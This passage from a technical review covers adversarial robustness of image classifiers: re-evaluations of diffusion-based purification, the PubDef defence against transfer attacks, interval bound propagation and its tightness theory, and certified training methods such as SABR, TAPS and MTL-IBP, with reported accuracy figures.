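The drop to about 20% partly reflects stricter scoring, which counts an image only if all ten runs classify it correctly. Even without an attack, only 76.56% of images met this standard in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Average accuracy over the ten runs under DiffHammer is closer to how accuracy was originally measured, but it is still about 29 points below the figure first reported. These tests used only 256 or 512 images, so differences of a few points between results mean little.

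Other purifiers did worse. MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide, had a reported robust accuracy of 92.67%. The original test missed the gradient through this guidance. Kassis and colleagues restored the gradient and measured 25.78% by majority vote over 128 runs. All 128 runs were correct for only 2.73% of images.

The two re-evaluations disagree about how much DiffHammer's selective attack matters. With corrected gradients, Kassis and colleagues found ordinary AutoAttack about as effective as DiffHammer against DiffPure and more effective against another purifier, GDMP. They argue that accurate gradients let an attacker steer the diffusion model, because it too is a neural network with exploitable errors. If so, there is no fixed set of vulnerable draws for the attacker to find.

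Evidence also suggests that DiffPure's remaining robustness comes more from randomness than from cleaning the input. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested purifiers when randomness could not protect them and concluded that they cannot remove adversarial perturbations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* likewise finds that purifiers mostly smooth perturbations and rarely restore the original image.

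Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 3.13%, even with a majority vote over 128 runs. The attack limits a measure of visible difference instead of the ℓ∞ norm, so this result is not comparable with those in the table. The same attack reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to 0.78%.

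*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* compares its randomised network with DiffPure's original result of 71.29%, although stronger attacks have lowered that figure.

### How defenders have responded

One response is to accept the randomness and take a majority vote over several purifications. Voting helped DiffPure considerably in the table, but ten votes require ten purifications, and the result was still far below the best adversarially trained network's 73.71%.

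Another approach, proposed in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, is to train the diffusion model against attacks. *ADBM* also describes a new purifier. Its evaluation, which uses full gradients and many random draws, finds that DiffPure has a robust accuracy of only 45.83%, so some researchers who propose purification defenses now accept much lower figures for DiffPure.

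Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) argue in *TARO* that searching for a cleaner image, as ScoreOpt does, is more robust than standard diffusion purification. Their method combines denoised images from several noise levels, using heavy noise to recover the overall structure and light noise to recover detail. They report that it is more robust than earlier purifiers, but warn that incorrect gradients can severely inflate results for this kind of defence.

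The DiffHammer results are evidence against search-based methods having a general advantage. LM, a close relative of ScoreOpt, had an average robust accuracy of 16.15%, compared with 42.54% for DiffPure. ScoreOpt itself was not tested, but its 67.68% now looks doubtful.

Putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier doesn't reliably help either. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, adding DiffPure lowered robust accuracy from 60.0% to about 54% on average. Wang's and Kassis's teams still consider diffusion models promising, but current purifiers have not shown an advantage over adversarial training against a well-informed attacker within the usual radius.

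### Defending against attacks from public models

Many companies keep their classifiers private, so an attacker cannot compute gradients on them. But a perturbation that fools one network often fools another. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on an available source model and submits the perturbed input to the private target.

In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) designed a defence for this situation. They assume that the attacker can use any public model for the same task and submit attacked images to the target, but cannot train a new model or learn from a long series of queries. They also assume that the target's weights and training data are secret.

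They describe the contest as a game in which the attacker chooses a source model and an attack algorithm. In the simplest version, the defender trains a separate network against each pair and chooses one network, possibly at random. With four source models and PGD as the only algorithm, this gives a four-by-four table of accuracies. Linear programming finds the best mixed strategy for each side, and the defender's expected accuracy is 73.0%.

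The defender can do much better by training a single network against all four attacks. Its loss is

L(f(x), y) + Σ πᵢ · L(f(xᵢ), y)

where xᵢ is the image attacked with pair i and πᵢ is the probability that the attacker chooses that pair. With equal probabilities, the network's accuracy was between 90.4% and 96.3% against each of the four attacks. The guarantee of an optimal strategy no longer applies, because the defender can now choose any weights. In practice, picking one attack at random for each training step worked about as well as more elaborate schemes.

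### Choosing the source models

Training against every public model would take a lot of compute. Sitawarin and colleagues found that how a source model was trained matters most, so they divide public models into four groups: ordinary training, ℓ∞ adversarial training, ℓ2 adversarial training, and training to resist common image corruptions. They start with one model per group, choosing the most robust one in the groups trained for robustness. They then test the defended network against attacks from the other public models. If one of these gives a stronger attack than the model chosen from its group, it replaces that model.

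On CIFAR-10, leaving out the ℓ2 model lowered robust accuracy by 28.5 points, and leaving out the corruption-resistant model lowered it by 31.7. Using 8, 12 or 24 sources instead of four raised robust accuracy by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. Suitable ℓ2 models were hard to find for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so those experiments used three groups.

The evaluation combined 24 public models with 11 attack algorithms, giving 264 attacks. Each cell below shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under the most effective of these attacks.

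| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% / 0.0% | 81.5% / 0.0% | 80.4% / 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% / 68.8% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 63.0% / 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% / 88.6% | 76.2% / 50.8% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

PubDef trained on only three or four of the 264 attacks but generalised well to the rest. Perturbations computed on four source models at once were no more effective, leaving 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Training is also faster than adversarial training, because the attacks don't depend on the network's changing weights, so the defender can prepare them in advance. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that 50 epochs take about half as long.

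Two features of the comparison favour PubDef. First, the adversarially trained networks had to share its architecture. The best larger network for CIFAR-10 now does better than the one in the table, even when the attacker knows everything about the larger network. Second, the scores use the single attack that works best across the whole test set, but an attacker who tried several source models on each image could succeed more often.

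### When the weaker attacker is a safe assumption

PubDef's assumptions suit a classifier that runs on a company's servers, for a task with no good public training set, where a failed attack has consequences. Sitawarin and colleagues give authentication and malware detection as examples. The assumptions fail if the company ships the model to users, who may extract its weights. They also fail if a well-funded attacker collects training data, perhaps using the target model's outputs as labels, and trains a private source model.

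An attacker with full access can reduce PubDef's accuracy to 0% by running PGD with enough steps. Square Attack, which needs only the network's output scores, is also effective, leaving PubDef with 8.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 queries, compared with 67.3% for adversarial training.

Adding random noise to each input raised these figures to 79.8% and 78.9%, respectively. But it lowered PubDef's clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%, which removes much of its main advantage. A company that can block repeated queries another way, such as by limiting or monitoring them, can avoid this drop in accuracy.

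## How do interval bounds prove robustness, and why do loose bounds train well?

The defences described so far are tested with attacks, but a failed attack does not prove that a network is robust. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues give an example in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*. They attacked an image of a handwritten "8" at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, using 200 steps of PGD from ten random starting points, and a small network still classified it correctly. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same radius that caused the network to misclassify it as a "2".

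Interval bound propagation (IBP) rules out such surprises by passing the whole set of allowed inputs through the network at once.

### Passing a range of inputs through a network

IBP starts with an interval of radius ε around each input value. It then computes an interval for every value in each layer from the intervals in the previous layer, ending with the logits.

A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds constants b. If the incoming intervals have centres x and radii δ, the outgoing ones have

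centre = Wx + b, radius = |W|δ

where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. The signs don't affect the radius because each incoming value can move in either direction. Most networks follow a linear layer with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. IBP applies the ReLU to both ends of the interval, so the range from −1 to 3 becomes 0 to 3.

For each wrong class, IBP then computes an upper bound on that class's logit minus the correct class's logit. If all these bounds are below zero, no allowed perturbation can change the label. If any bound is above zero, the result is inconclusive, because either the network is vulnerable or the bound is too loose.

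IBP's bounds are loose because it tracks an interval for each value but not how the values depend on each other. For example, a small network's first layer might compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and its second layer might add the results, so the output is 2x₁. If each input can change by up to ε, the output can change by up to 2ε. But IBP gives each intermediate value a radius of 2ε, and therefore gives their sum a radius of 4ε. The output could only move that far if both intermediate values reached their maximums together, which is impossible because the first is largest when x₂ is high and the second when x₂ is low.

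This loss of precision can prevent IBP from certifying a robust prediction. Suppose the inputs are 0.5 and 0.2, and ε is 0.1. The intermediate values are 0.7 and 0.3, each with a radius of 0.2, so they stay positive and a ReLU would not change them. Suppose also that the output, 1.0, is the correct class's logit, and that the only other class always has a logit of 0.7. The correct class's true minimum logit is 0.8, so the prediction is robust. But IBP can't certify it, because its lower bound on that logit is 0.6, which is less than 0.7.

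Gowal and colleagues avoid some of this loss by bounding the difference between two logits directly. Suppose the correct logit is h + 1 and the wrong one is h, where h lies between 0 and 1. The wrong logit minus the correct one is always −1. Separate bounds would only show that the wrong logit is at most 1 and the correct one at least 1, which isn't enough for a certificate because it allows a tie.

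IBP's main advantage is speed, since it takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

### Tighter bounds and complete verification

More precise methods track how each value depends on the input. DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN, bounds every value from above and below with linear functions. In the example, it recovers 2x₁ and gives the exact radius of 2ε.

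DeepPoly loses precision only at unstable ReLUs, whose inputs can be either negative or positive. The graph of a ReLU bends at zero, so methods of this kind enclose it in a simpler convex region, called a convex relaxation. Suppose the input v lies between −1 and 1:

- **IBP** allows any output from 0 to 1, whatever v is.
- **The triangle relaxation** requires the output to be at least 0, at least v and at most (v + 1)/2. At v = −0.5, this leaves a range of 0 to 0.25.
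- **DeepPoly** keeps the triangle's upper line but only one of its two lower lines.

The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU. Multi-neuron relaxations are tighter because they bound several ReLUs together, but they take much more computation.

All these methods are incomplete, meaning they can fail to certify an image on which the network is robust. A complete method always gives the right answer if it has enough time, and the leading one is branch and bound. When a relaxation can't determine whether the network is robust, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one where the ReLU's input is negative and its output is zero, and one where its input is positive and its output equals the input. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the bounds become tighter. The verifier then splits any undecided case again.

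With 30 unstable ReLUs, there could be more than a billion cases, so researchers set a time limit and count undecided images as uncertified. Gowal and colleagues, who used a different exact solver, allowed ten minutes per image before switching to a relaxation.

### The puzzle of loose bounds

Certified training uses the bounds to compute a loss at least as high as any an attacker could cause. For each training image, it applies cross-entropy to the lower bound of the correct class's logit and the upper bounds of the others. Adversarial training instead minimises an underestimate of the worst-case loss.

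A researcher can train with one kind of bound and certify with another. Gowal and colleagues found that IBP worked better for training if they started with a radius of zero, raised it slowly, and gradually gave the worst-case loss more weight relative to the ordinary loss. They raised the best certified accuracy for a single network from 21.78% to 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and from 80.68% to 91.95% on MNIST at 0.3.

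In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared relaxations. They first measured each one's tightness by how much it could certify on a normally trained MNIST network as the radius grew. They then trained the same architecture with each relaxation and measured certified accuracy at a radius of 0.3.

| Relaxation used in training | Tightness score | Certified accuracy |
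|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (exact linear layers, IBP at unstable ReLUs) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (DeepPoly for the output, IBP for earlier layers) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (two parallel lines around each unstable ReLU) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% |

IBP had the loosest bounds, yet it got the best result on five of the six combinations of dataset and network. On the sixth, CROWN-IBP beat it by 0.7 points.

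hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, so it can certify every image that IBP certifies on the same network. It would therefore certify at least 86.8% of images on the IBP-trained network. Training with hBox reached only 83.7%, even though better weights existed. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that tighter bounds make the loss harder to minimise, for two reasons.

First, some bounds jump as the weights change. For example, the function ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and training adjusts w, has a true minimum of 1 for any w up to 1. DeepPoly's lower line depends on which end of the ReLU's input interval is further from zero. When w is zero or slightly below, DeepPoly uses the constant line and correctly gives a lower bound of 1. When w is slightly above zero, it uses the sloped line and gives a bound close to 0. The gradient on either side of the jump does not reflect it.

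Second, tight bounds can be very complicated functions of the weights. As the first layer's weights move along a line, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear, while DeepPoly's are ratios of polynomials. In the worst case, the degree of these polynomials can reach 60,000 in a network with just three linear layers of 100 neurons. Such functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck. Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the relaxations, but fixing one problem often made another worse, and none of their modified versions beat IBP.

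### Does a smoother loss help tight bounds?

If a jagged loss is the problem, smoothing it should help. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which turns jumps into slopes. They certified every network with the same complete verifier, so the choice of verifier could not explain differences in the results.

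For a three-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, smoothing raised DeepPoly's certified accuracy from 36.72% to 38.95%, above the 37.69% from ordinary IBP training. But at 8/255, it lowered DeepPoly's result from 22.97% to 22.19%, while ordinary IBP training reached 25.72%. The experiment supports the optimisation account at 2/255 but not at 8/255. The smoothing method was also slow and imprecise, so its failure at 8/255 could have more than one cause.

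A version that needs less computation, which averages gradients at two randomly altered copies of the weights, made it possible to train deeper networks. With five layers at 2/255, DeepPoly reached 54.91% with smoothing and 53.16% without, while IBP reached 45.36%. The paradox doesn't always hold, since DeepPoly beat IBP by 7.8 points here even without smoothing.

DeepPoly took too much computation for the larger seven-layer network that leading methods use. On that network, a method that mixes IBP with adversarial training reached 63.24%. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that IBP-based methods still give the best results, but that recent progress has been smaller than researchers claimed.

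### How exact can interval bounds become?

Problems with tight bounds don't explain why loose ones work so well. Gowal and colleagues suggested that a network adapts during training until IBP's bounds are no longer loose. To measure this, *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) defines propagation tightness as the exact radius of the output divided by the radius that IBP computes. It is 2ε/4ε = 0.5 in the earlier example and 1 when IBP is exact. Unlike the score in the table above, it describes a network rather than a relaxation.

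The theory is simplest for a network with linear layers and no ReLUs. With weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the two radii are

exact: |W₂W₁|ε, IBP: |W₂||W₁|ε

The exact calculation multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative terms can cancel, whereas IBP takes absolute values first, which prevents this cancellation.

Each input affects each output through several paths, one for every intermediate value. The two radii are equal for every input exactly when the nonzero contributions from any one input to any one output all have the same sign, so none cancel. In the example, x₁ contributes +1 through both paths, but x₂ contributes +1 through one and −1 through the other, so IBP is not exact.

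This condition greatly restricts what the network can compute. If all the weights are nonzero, any two outputs must respond either in the same direction to every input or in opposite directions to every input. For example, if brightening one pixel raises the logits for both "cat" and "dog", brightening another pixel can't raise one and lower the other. For a network with 10 inputs and 10 outputs, training can choose only 19 of the 100 signs freely. Mao and colleagues see this as a reason networks that are easy to certify with IBP tend to have low clean accuracy.

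### Tightness before and during training

Networks start far from this condition because their initial weights are random. The path contributions then have random signs and mostly cancel in the exact calculation, just as random noise mostly cancels in a linear classifier. For two linear layers with d intermediate values, the ratio of the average exact radius to the average interval radius is about √(π/(2d)). This is 0.056 when d is 500, and quadrupling d halves it.

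Depth has a much stronger effect, because tightness falls at least exponentially with the number of layers. For six layers of width 500, tightness is below 0.0002. Multiplying all the weights by a constant scales both radii by the same factor, so starting with smaller weights doesn't make the bounds tighter.

Mao and colleagues proved that IBP training pushes tightness up under certain conditions. Let R(ε) be the average IBP loss at radius ε, so that R(0) is the ordinary loss and R(ε) − R(0) is the extra loss due to perturbations. The theorem shows that a very small gradient step to reduce this extra loss does not reduce tightness. It assumes that:

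- the network is linear, and its inputs lie between −1 and 1;
- tightness is the same for every pair of input and output, and changes smoothly with the weights;
- as the weights change, the exact effect of each input on each output changes proportionally less than IBP's version of it, by a factor of at most c.

c must satisfy 2Mc(1 + c) ≤ 1 − c, where M is the largest exact output radius per unit of ε. This allows c to be at most 0.28 when M = 1 and about 0.05 when M = 10. In the second case, the exact effects can change by at most about a twentieth as much as IBP's.

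The revised paper formalises all its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The conclusion therefore follows from the assumptions, but trained networks may not satisfy them. Real networks contain ReLUs, and their tightness is unlikely to be the same everywhere. The theorem also covers only the extra loss, and the ordinary loss could reduce tightness again.

### What happens in trained networks

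For ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues measured tightness in a very small region around each image, where the same neurons stay active and the network is effectively linear. On a small MNIST network, this local measurement differed from the exact tightness by at most about 0.5% at radii up to the training radius of 0.05, and by 2.2% at twice that radius.

They then trained three-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at many radii. Tightness rose with the radius under IBP training, reaching 0.98, but hardly changed under PGD training. The next table gives results for a four-layer network. It includes IBP-R, a form of adversarial training that uses IBP only as a light penalty. The IBP-R accuracies come from earlier work.

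| Training method | Radius | Clean accuracy | Propagation tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | Not reported |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | Not reported |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

These results support the idea that networks adapt to IBP. The IBP bounds are very loose for a PGD-trained network but almost exact for one trained with IBP at 8/255. Clean accuracy falls as the bounds get tighter, as expected if exact bounds restrict the network, although the training methods also differ in other ways.

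Near-exact bounds are not always worth this loss of accuracy. At 2/255, IBP-R had a tightness of only 0.033, but its certified accuracy was almost 11 points higher than IBP's. This is possible because a complete verifier can certify networks even when their IBP bounds are loose. At 8/255, IBP did better. The result at 2/255 helps explain why newer methods such as SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP apply IBP less strictly.

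### Width helps more than depth

Extra layers normally let a network fit its training data better, but they also make IBP's bounds looser. Mao and colleagues used IBP to train networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. IBP-certified accuracy on the training set peaked at seven layers, the usual depth in certified training, and then fell. Tightness dropped quickly up to seven layers and then rose, which suggests that keeping the bounds usable in deeper networks required sacrificing more flexibility.

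Widening the seven-layer network steadily improved training accuracy, with diminishing returns. Another theorem in the paper suggests why narrow layers are a problem. Images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so a narrow layer can preserve all the information in them, but the allowed perturbations extend in every pixel direction. If a random linear layer compresses a very large input to 100 values and the next layer reconstructs it, the exact radius grows about 8-fold and IBP's radius about 64-fold. A layer as wide as the input can avoid this growth.

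Doubling or quadrupling the standard width raised certified accuracy on test images by only 0.1 to 1.2 points in most settings. Mao and colleagues write that it improved in every setting, but in their table it fell from 34.17% to 33.98% with IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Width mattered much more for a small fully connected network on MNIST. Widening its six hidden layers from 100 to 400 neurons raised certified accuracy from 67.71% to 79.89%, while tightness fell from 0.871 to 0.803.

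### Which functions allow exact bounds?

Even with perfect training, a relaxation might rule out some useful functions. Many networks can compute the same function, and a relaxation may give exact bounds for some of them but not others. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023), Baader, Müller and colleagues study continuous piecewise linear functions, which are the functions that ReLU networks compute. They ask which of these functions have at least one network that a given relaxation analyses exactly on every input interval.

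For functions of a single input, the answers known at the time were:

| Relaxation | Functions that only rise or only fall | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Yes | No | No |
| DeepPoly and triangle | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Multi-neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes |

IBP can bound a rising function exactly because a network can build the function from rising steps. All the steps are highest at the same end of the interval, so adding their upper bounds gives the true maximum. This doesn't work for |x|, which a network can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −1 and 1, each term can reach 1, so IBP gives a maximum of 2, although the true maximum is 1. Mirman and colleagues had earlier proved that no ReLU network for |x| avoids this problem.

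Tighter relaxations can also be exact for more of the networks that compute a given function. For a convex function with ten bends, each ReLU in a simple one-layer network can face left or right, which gives 1,024 versions, and the triangle relaxation is exact for all of them. Baader and colleagues found only one network of a similar form that DeepPoly bounds exactly when it always uses the constant lower line. They suggest that tighter bounds could make more good solutions available, if training can reach them.

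With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails to give exact bounds on a function as simple as max(x, y). The obvious network computes y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, then x − y lies between −1 and 1, and the triangle's upper bound on ReLU(x − y) is (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, although the true maximum is 1.

Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network for this function does better. They look at a small region around a point where x = y, chosen so that every ReLU either keeps its state or switches exactly where x = y. Within that region, they can replace the whole network with a single ReLU and a linear term without making the bounds looser. To compute the maximum, this simplified network has to be y + ReLU(x − y), whose bound is too high. The triangle relaxation is the tightest for a single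 ReLU, so the result also covers IBP and DeepPoly.

This limit applies only to exact bounds. Baader and two colleagues proved in 2020 that ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region with IBP bounds as close to exact as desired. The impossibility result therefore doesn't limit certified accuracy, though a network with nearly exact bounds may be impractically large or hard to find.

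### Can multi-neuron relaxations escape the limit?

Bounding several neurons together solves the problem with max(x, y). A multi-neuron relaxation can use the fact that ReLU(x − y) is never more than 1 − y when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Adding y then gives the correct maximum of 1.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*. For any continuous piecewise-linear function and any input region with flat sides, some network computes the function there and has exact multi-neuron bounds. But the proof doesn't show how to find such a network without already knowing the bounds, because its construction adds a final stage that clips the output to its true minimum and maximum.

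They also proved that multi-neuron relaxations are not exact for every network, even if they treat all the neurons in a layer together. In their example, the first part of a network can output the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not their midpoint (1, 1). Any convex region that contains both pairs must also contain the midpoint. The rest of the network maps a pair (u₁, u₂) to |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. This is 0 at the midpoint but at least 1 at every pair the first part can output, so the relaxation's lower bound is wrong by at least 1. Larger output weights can make the error as large as desired. Treating several layers together doesn't remove the problem unless the relaxation covers the whole network at once.

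A complete verifier therefore still has to split the problem into cases. Multi-neuron bounds never need more cases than single-neuron bounds in the worst case, and sometimes need exponentially fewer, but each case takes longer to analyse. The theory also suggests training with multi-neuron bounds, though the 2024 paper leaves practical methods to future work.

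## Which training methods best combine certified robustness with accuracy?

Attacks underestimate the worst-case loss, and training on them alone can produce a network that is hard to certify. IBP overestimates the loss, and training on it alone can reduce accuracy. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained the same seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 with each method at a radius of 2/255. Training with PGD attacks gave 88.67% clean accuracy and 72.41% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but a complete verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. With IBP training, the verifier certified 55.99% of images, but clean accuracy was only 67.49%.

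The leading methods therefore combine the two estimates. To compare them, it helps to write cross-entropy in terms of the negative margins M_j, where M_j is the logit of wrong class j minus that of the correct class:

L = ln(1 + Σ exp(M_j))

Let a_j be the value of M_j on the attacked image, and let u_j be the upper bound that IBP gives for M_j over the whole radius. Using a_j in the formula gives the attack loss L_adv, and using u_j gives the IBP loss L_IBP.

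Suppose there are two classes, with a = −1 and u = 3. The attack fails to change the label, but IBP can't rule out an error. L_adv is 0.31 and L_IBP is 3.05. If the true maximum of M is −0.5, the true worst-case loss is 0.47.

### SABR: interval bounds on a small box

SABR, which Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Certified Training*, applies IBP to only part of the allowed region. The designer picks a ratio λ between 0 and 1, and the method then takes three steps for each training image:

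1. Run PGD to find a damaging perturbation within the radius ε.
2. Move the attacked image back towards the original until a box of radius λε around it fits inside the allowed region.
3. Run IBP on that small box and use its bounds in the loss.

For example, suppose an input value is 100, the radius is 8 and λ is 0.25. The allowed range is 92 to 108, and the small box has a radius of 2. If PGD raises the value to 108, the box is centred on 106 and covers 104 to 108. With x′ for the centre of the box, the loss is

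L_SABR = ln(1 + Σ exp(u_j(x′, λε)))

Shrinking the box tightens the bounds more than proportionally. Linear layers multiply every radius by a fixed factor, but ReLUs don't. If a ReLU's input is centred on −1 with a radius of 3, the output ranges from 0 to 2. Halving the input radius to 1.5 makes the output range from 0 to 0.5, which is a quarter as wide. Müller and colleagues proved that the average output radius grows faster than the input radius when negative inputs are more common than positive ones of the same size, and they observed this kind of imbalance in trained networks.

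### TAPS: interval bounds first, then an attack

*Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAPS, which switches from IBP to an attack partway through the network. IBP passes the full allowed region through the first layers, giving a box that contains all possible intermediate values. PGD then searches this box for values that make the remaining layers misclassify the image. IBP overestimates the worst-case loss because the box includes combinations that the first layers can't produce, but PGD may miss the worst point in the box and underestimate the loss, so the errors partly cancel.

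The loss is

L_TAPS = ln(1 + Σ exp(max over z in the box of M_j(z)))

where z stands for the intermediate values. TAPS runs a separate attack for each wrong class, as BETA does, because a single attack on cross-entropy can miss an error. The choice can matter a great deal. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, with only one ReLU layer after the switch, training with a single attack collapsed and clean accuracy was 31.47%. With separate attacks it was 97.94%.

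Joining the two parts creates a difficulty. The weights of the first layers affect the loss through the ends of the box, but PGD returns a point inside the box, and there is no well-defined gradient linking that point to the ends. TAPS uses a substitute called the gradient connector. If an intermediate value has bounds lo and hi and PGD picks z, the share of the gradient that goes to the lower end is

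max(0, 1 − (z − lo) / (c · (hi − lo)))

with c normally set to 0.5. The upper end has a mirror-image formula. If the box runs from 0 to 1 and PGD picks 0.1, 80% of the gradient goes to the lower end and none to the upper end. A simpler rule would pass on the gradient only when z lies exactly on an end of the box, but then a tiny movement of that end could switch the gradient off. This rule gave lower accuracy in tests. An older method, COLT, also attacked intermediate boxes but had no connector. It had to train the network in stages, and a four-layer network took almost two days.

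TAPS also multiplies its loss by the IBP loss, which keeps the network easy to verify. For an MNIST network trained at a perturbation radius of 0.3, this factor left accuracy under attack at about 94%, but it raised the share of tested images that the verifier certified from 17.5% to 93.62% and cut the average verification time per image from 817 seconds to 6.9.

Mao and colleagues also combined TAPS with SABR by starting from SABR's small box instead of the full region. They call this version STAPS.

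### Weighted averages and expressive losses

SABR and TAPS both need some machinery to land between the two estimates. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, simply average them, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

- **CC-IBP** averages the logit differences and then computes the loss: ln(1 + Σ exp[(1 − α) · a_j + α · u_j]).
- **MTL-IBP** averages the losses themselves: (1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_IBP.
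- **Exp-IBP** averages the logarithms of the losses, which amounts to multiplying powers of them: L_adv^(1−α) · L_IBP^α.

In the two-class example with α = 0.1, CC-IBP takes a weighted average of −1 and 3 to get −0.6, which gives a loss of 0.44. The loss is 0.59 for MTL-IBP and 0.39 for Exp-IBP, so the same α has a different effect in each method. MTL-IBP's loss is always at least as high as the other two.

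De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if it equals the attack loss at α = 0, equals the IBP loss at α = 1, and rises continuously between them as α increases. All three averages qualify, and so does SABR, with λ as the weight. They argue that this flexibility matters more than the particular formula, because the best setting varies so much. On CIFAR-10, CC-IBP's best trade-offs came at an α of about 0.01 for radius 2/255 and about 0.5 for 8/255. Complete verifiers are less effective at the larger radius, so training has to rely more on IBP.

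### Does a closer estimate train a better network?

One argument for TAPS is that it estimates the worst-case loss more precisely. On a small MNIST network, its average error was about a fifth of SABR's, and SABR's was about a sixth of IBP's. It seems natural that a more accurate loss would produce a better network.

De Palma and colleagues tested whether training losses that match the worst-case loss more closely produce better networks. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR, using five values of α for each method and radius. They then ran branch and bound for 15 seconds on each logit difference to get a tight upper bound on the worst-case loss, and judged each network by the sum of its ordinary loss and this bound on held-out images. The best network was often not the one whose training loss had matched the bound most closely. The better networks had training losses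 above the bound at radius 2/255 and below it at 8/255.

The result at 2/255 is more convincing because branch and bound can overestimate the worst case. A training loss above its bound is therefore certainly too high, but one below it might be close to the true worst case. The test also computed bounds for only 100 images. Still, the test counts against treating precision as the goal. A training loss also has to produce a network that a verifier can analyse, and an accurate estimate of the worst case doesn't necessarily do that.

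### The proof comes after training

A low value of any of these losses does not prove that a network is robust. SABR leaves out most of the allowed region, PGD may miss the worst point in TAPS's box, and an average of an underestimate and an overestimate can be above or below the true worst-case loss. Researchers therefore call these losses unsound, unlike IBP's own loss.

The certificates are still valid because researchers compute them after training with a sound verifier, which never certifies an image that an allowed perturbation could make the network misclassify. The verifier uses only the finished weights, so the certificates hold however the network was trained. These studies use branch and bound with a time limit per image. In *CTBENCH*, the verifier certified 64.41% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 for a network trained with MTL-IBP, and 67.69% survived the attacks. For the IBP-trained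 network, the two figures were 0.11 points apart.

### Accuracy as first reported

The table shows clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, as originally published. TinyImageNet has 200 classes. The IBP row gives results for the improved version of IBP by Shi and colleagues from 2021.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84% / 52.85% | 48.94% / 34.97% | 25.92% / 17.87% |
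| SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 52.38% / 35.13% | 28.85% / 20.46% |
| TAPS | 75.09% / 61.56% | 49.76% / 35.10% | 28.34% / 20.82% |
| STAPS | 79.76% / 62.98% | 52.82% / 34.65% | 28.98% / 22.16% |
| CC-IBP | 80.09% / 63.78% | 53.71% / 35.27% | 38.61% / 26.39% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 53.35% / 35.44% | 37.56% / 26.09% |

The 22% on TinyImageNet that Mao and colleagues highlight came from STAPS. TAPS alone certified 20.82%.

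At 2/255, the mixed methods improved greatly on IBP in both columns. At 8/255, they raised clean accuracy by up to five points but certified almost the same share of images. SortNet, a specialised architecture that limits how fast its outputs can change, had the best certified accuracy at 8/255 (40.39%) but did worse than SABR on the other two benchmarks.

Much of the large apparent lead of CC-IBP and MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet came from tuning. When De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR themselves, it performed about as well as these two methods, which are their own. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, they raised the best certified accuracy at 1/255 from 9.54% to 13.30%, with a clean accuracy of only 22.73%. Certified training therefore remained far from practical on a dataset with 1,000 classes.

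### What uniform tuning changed

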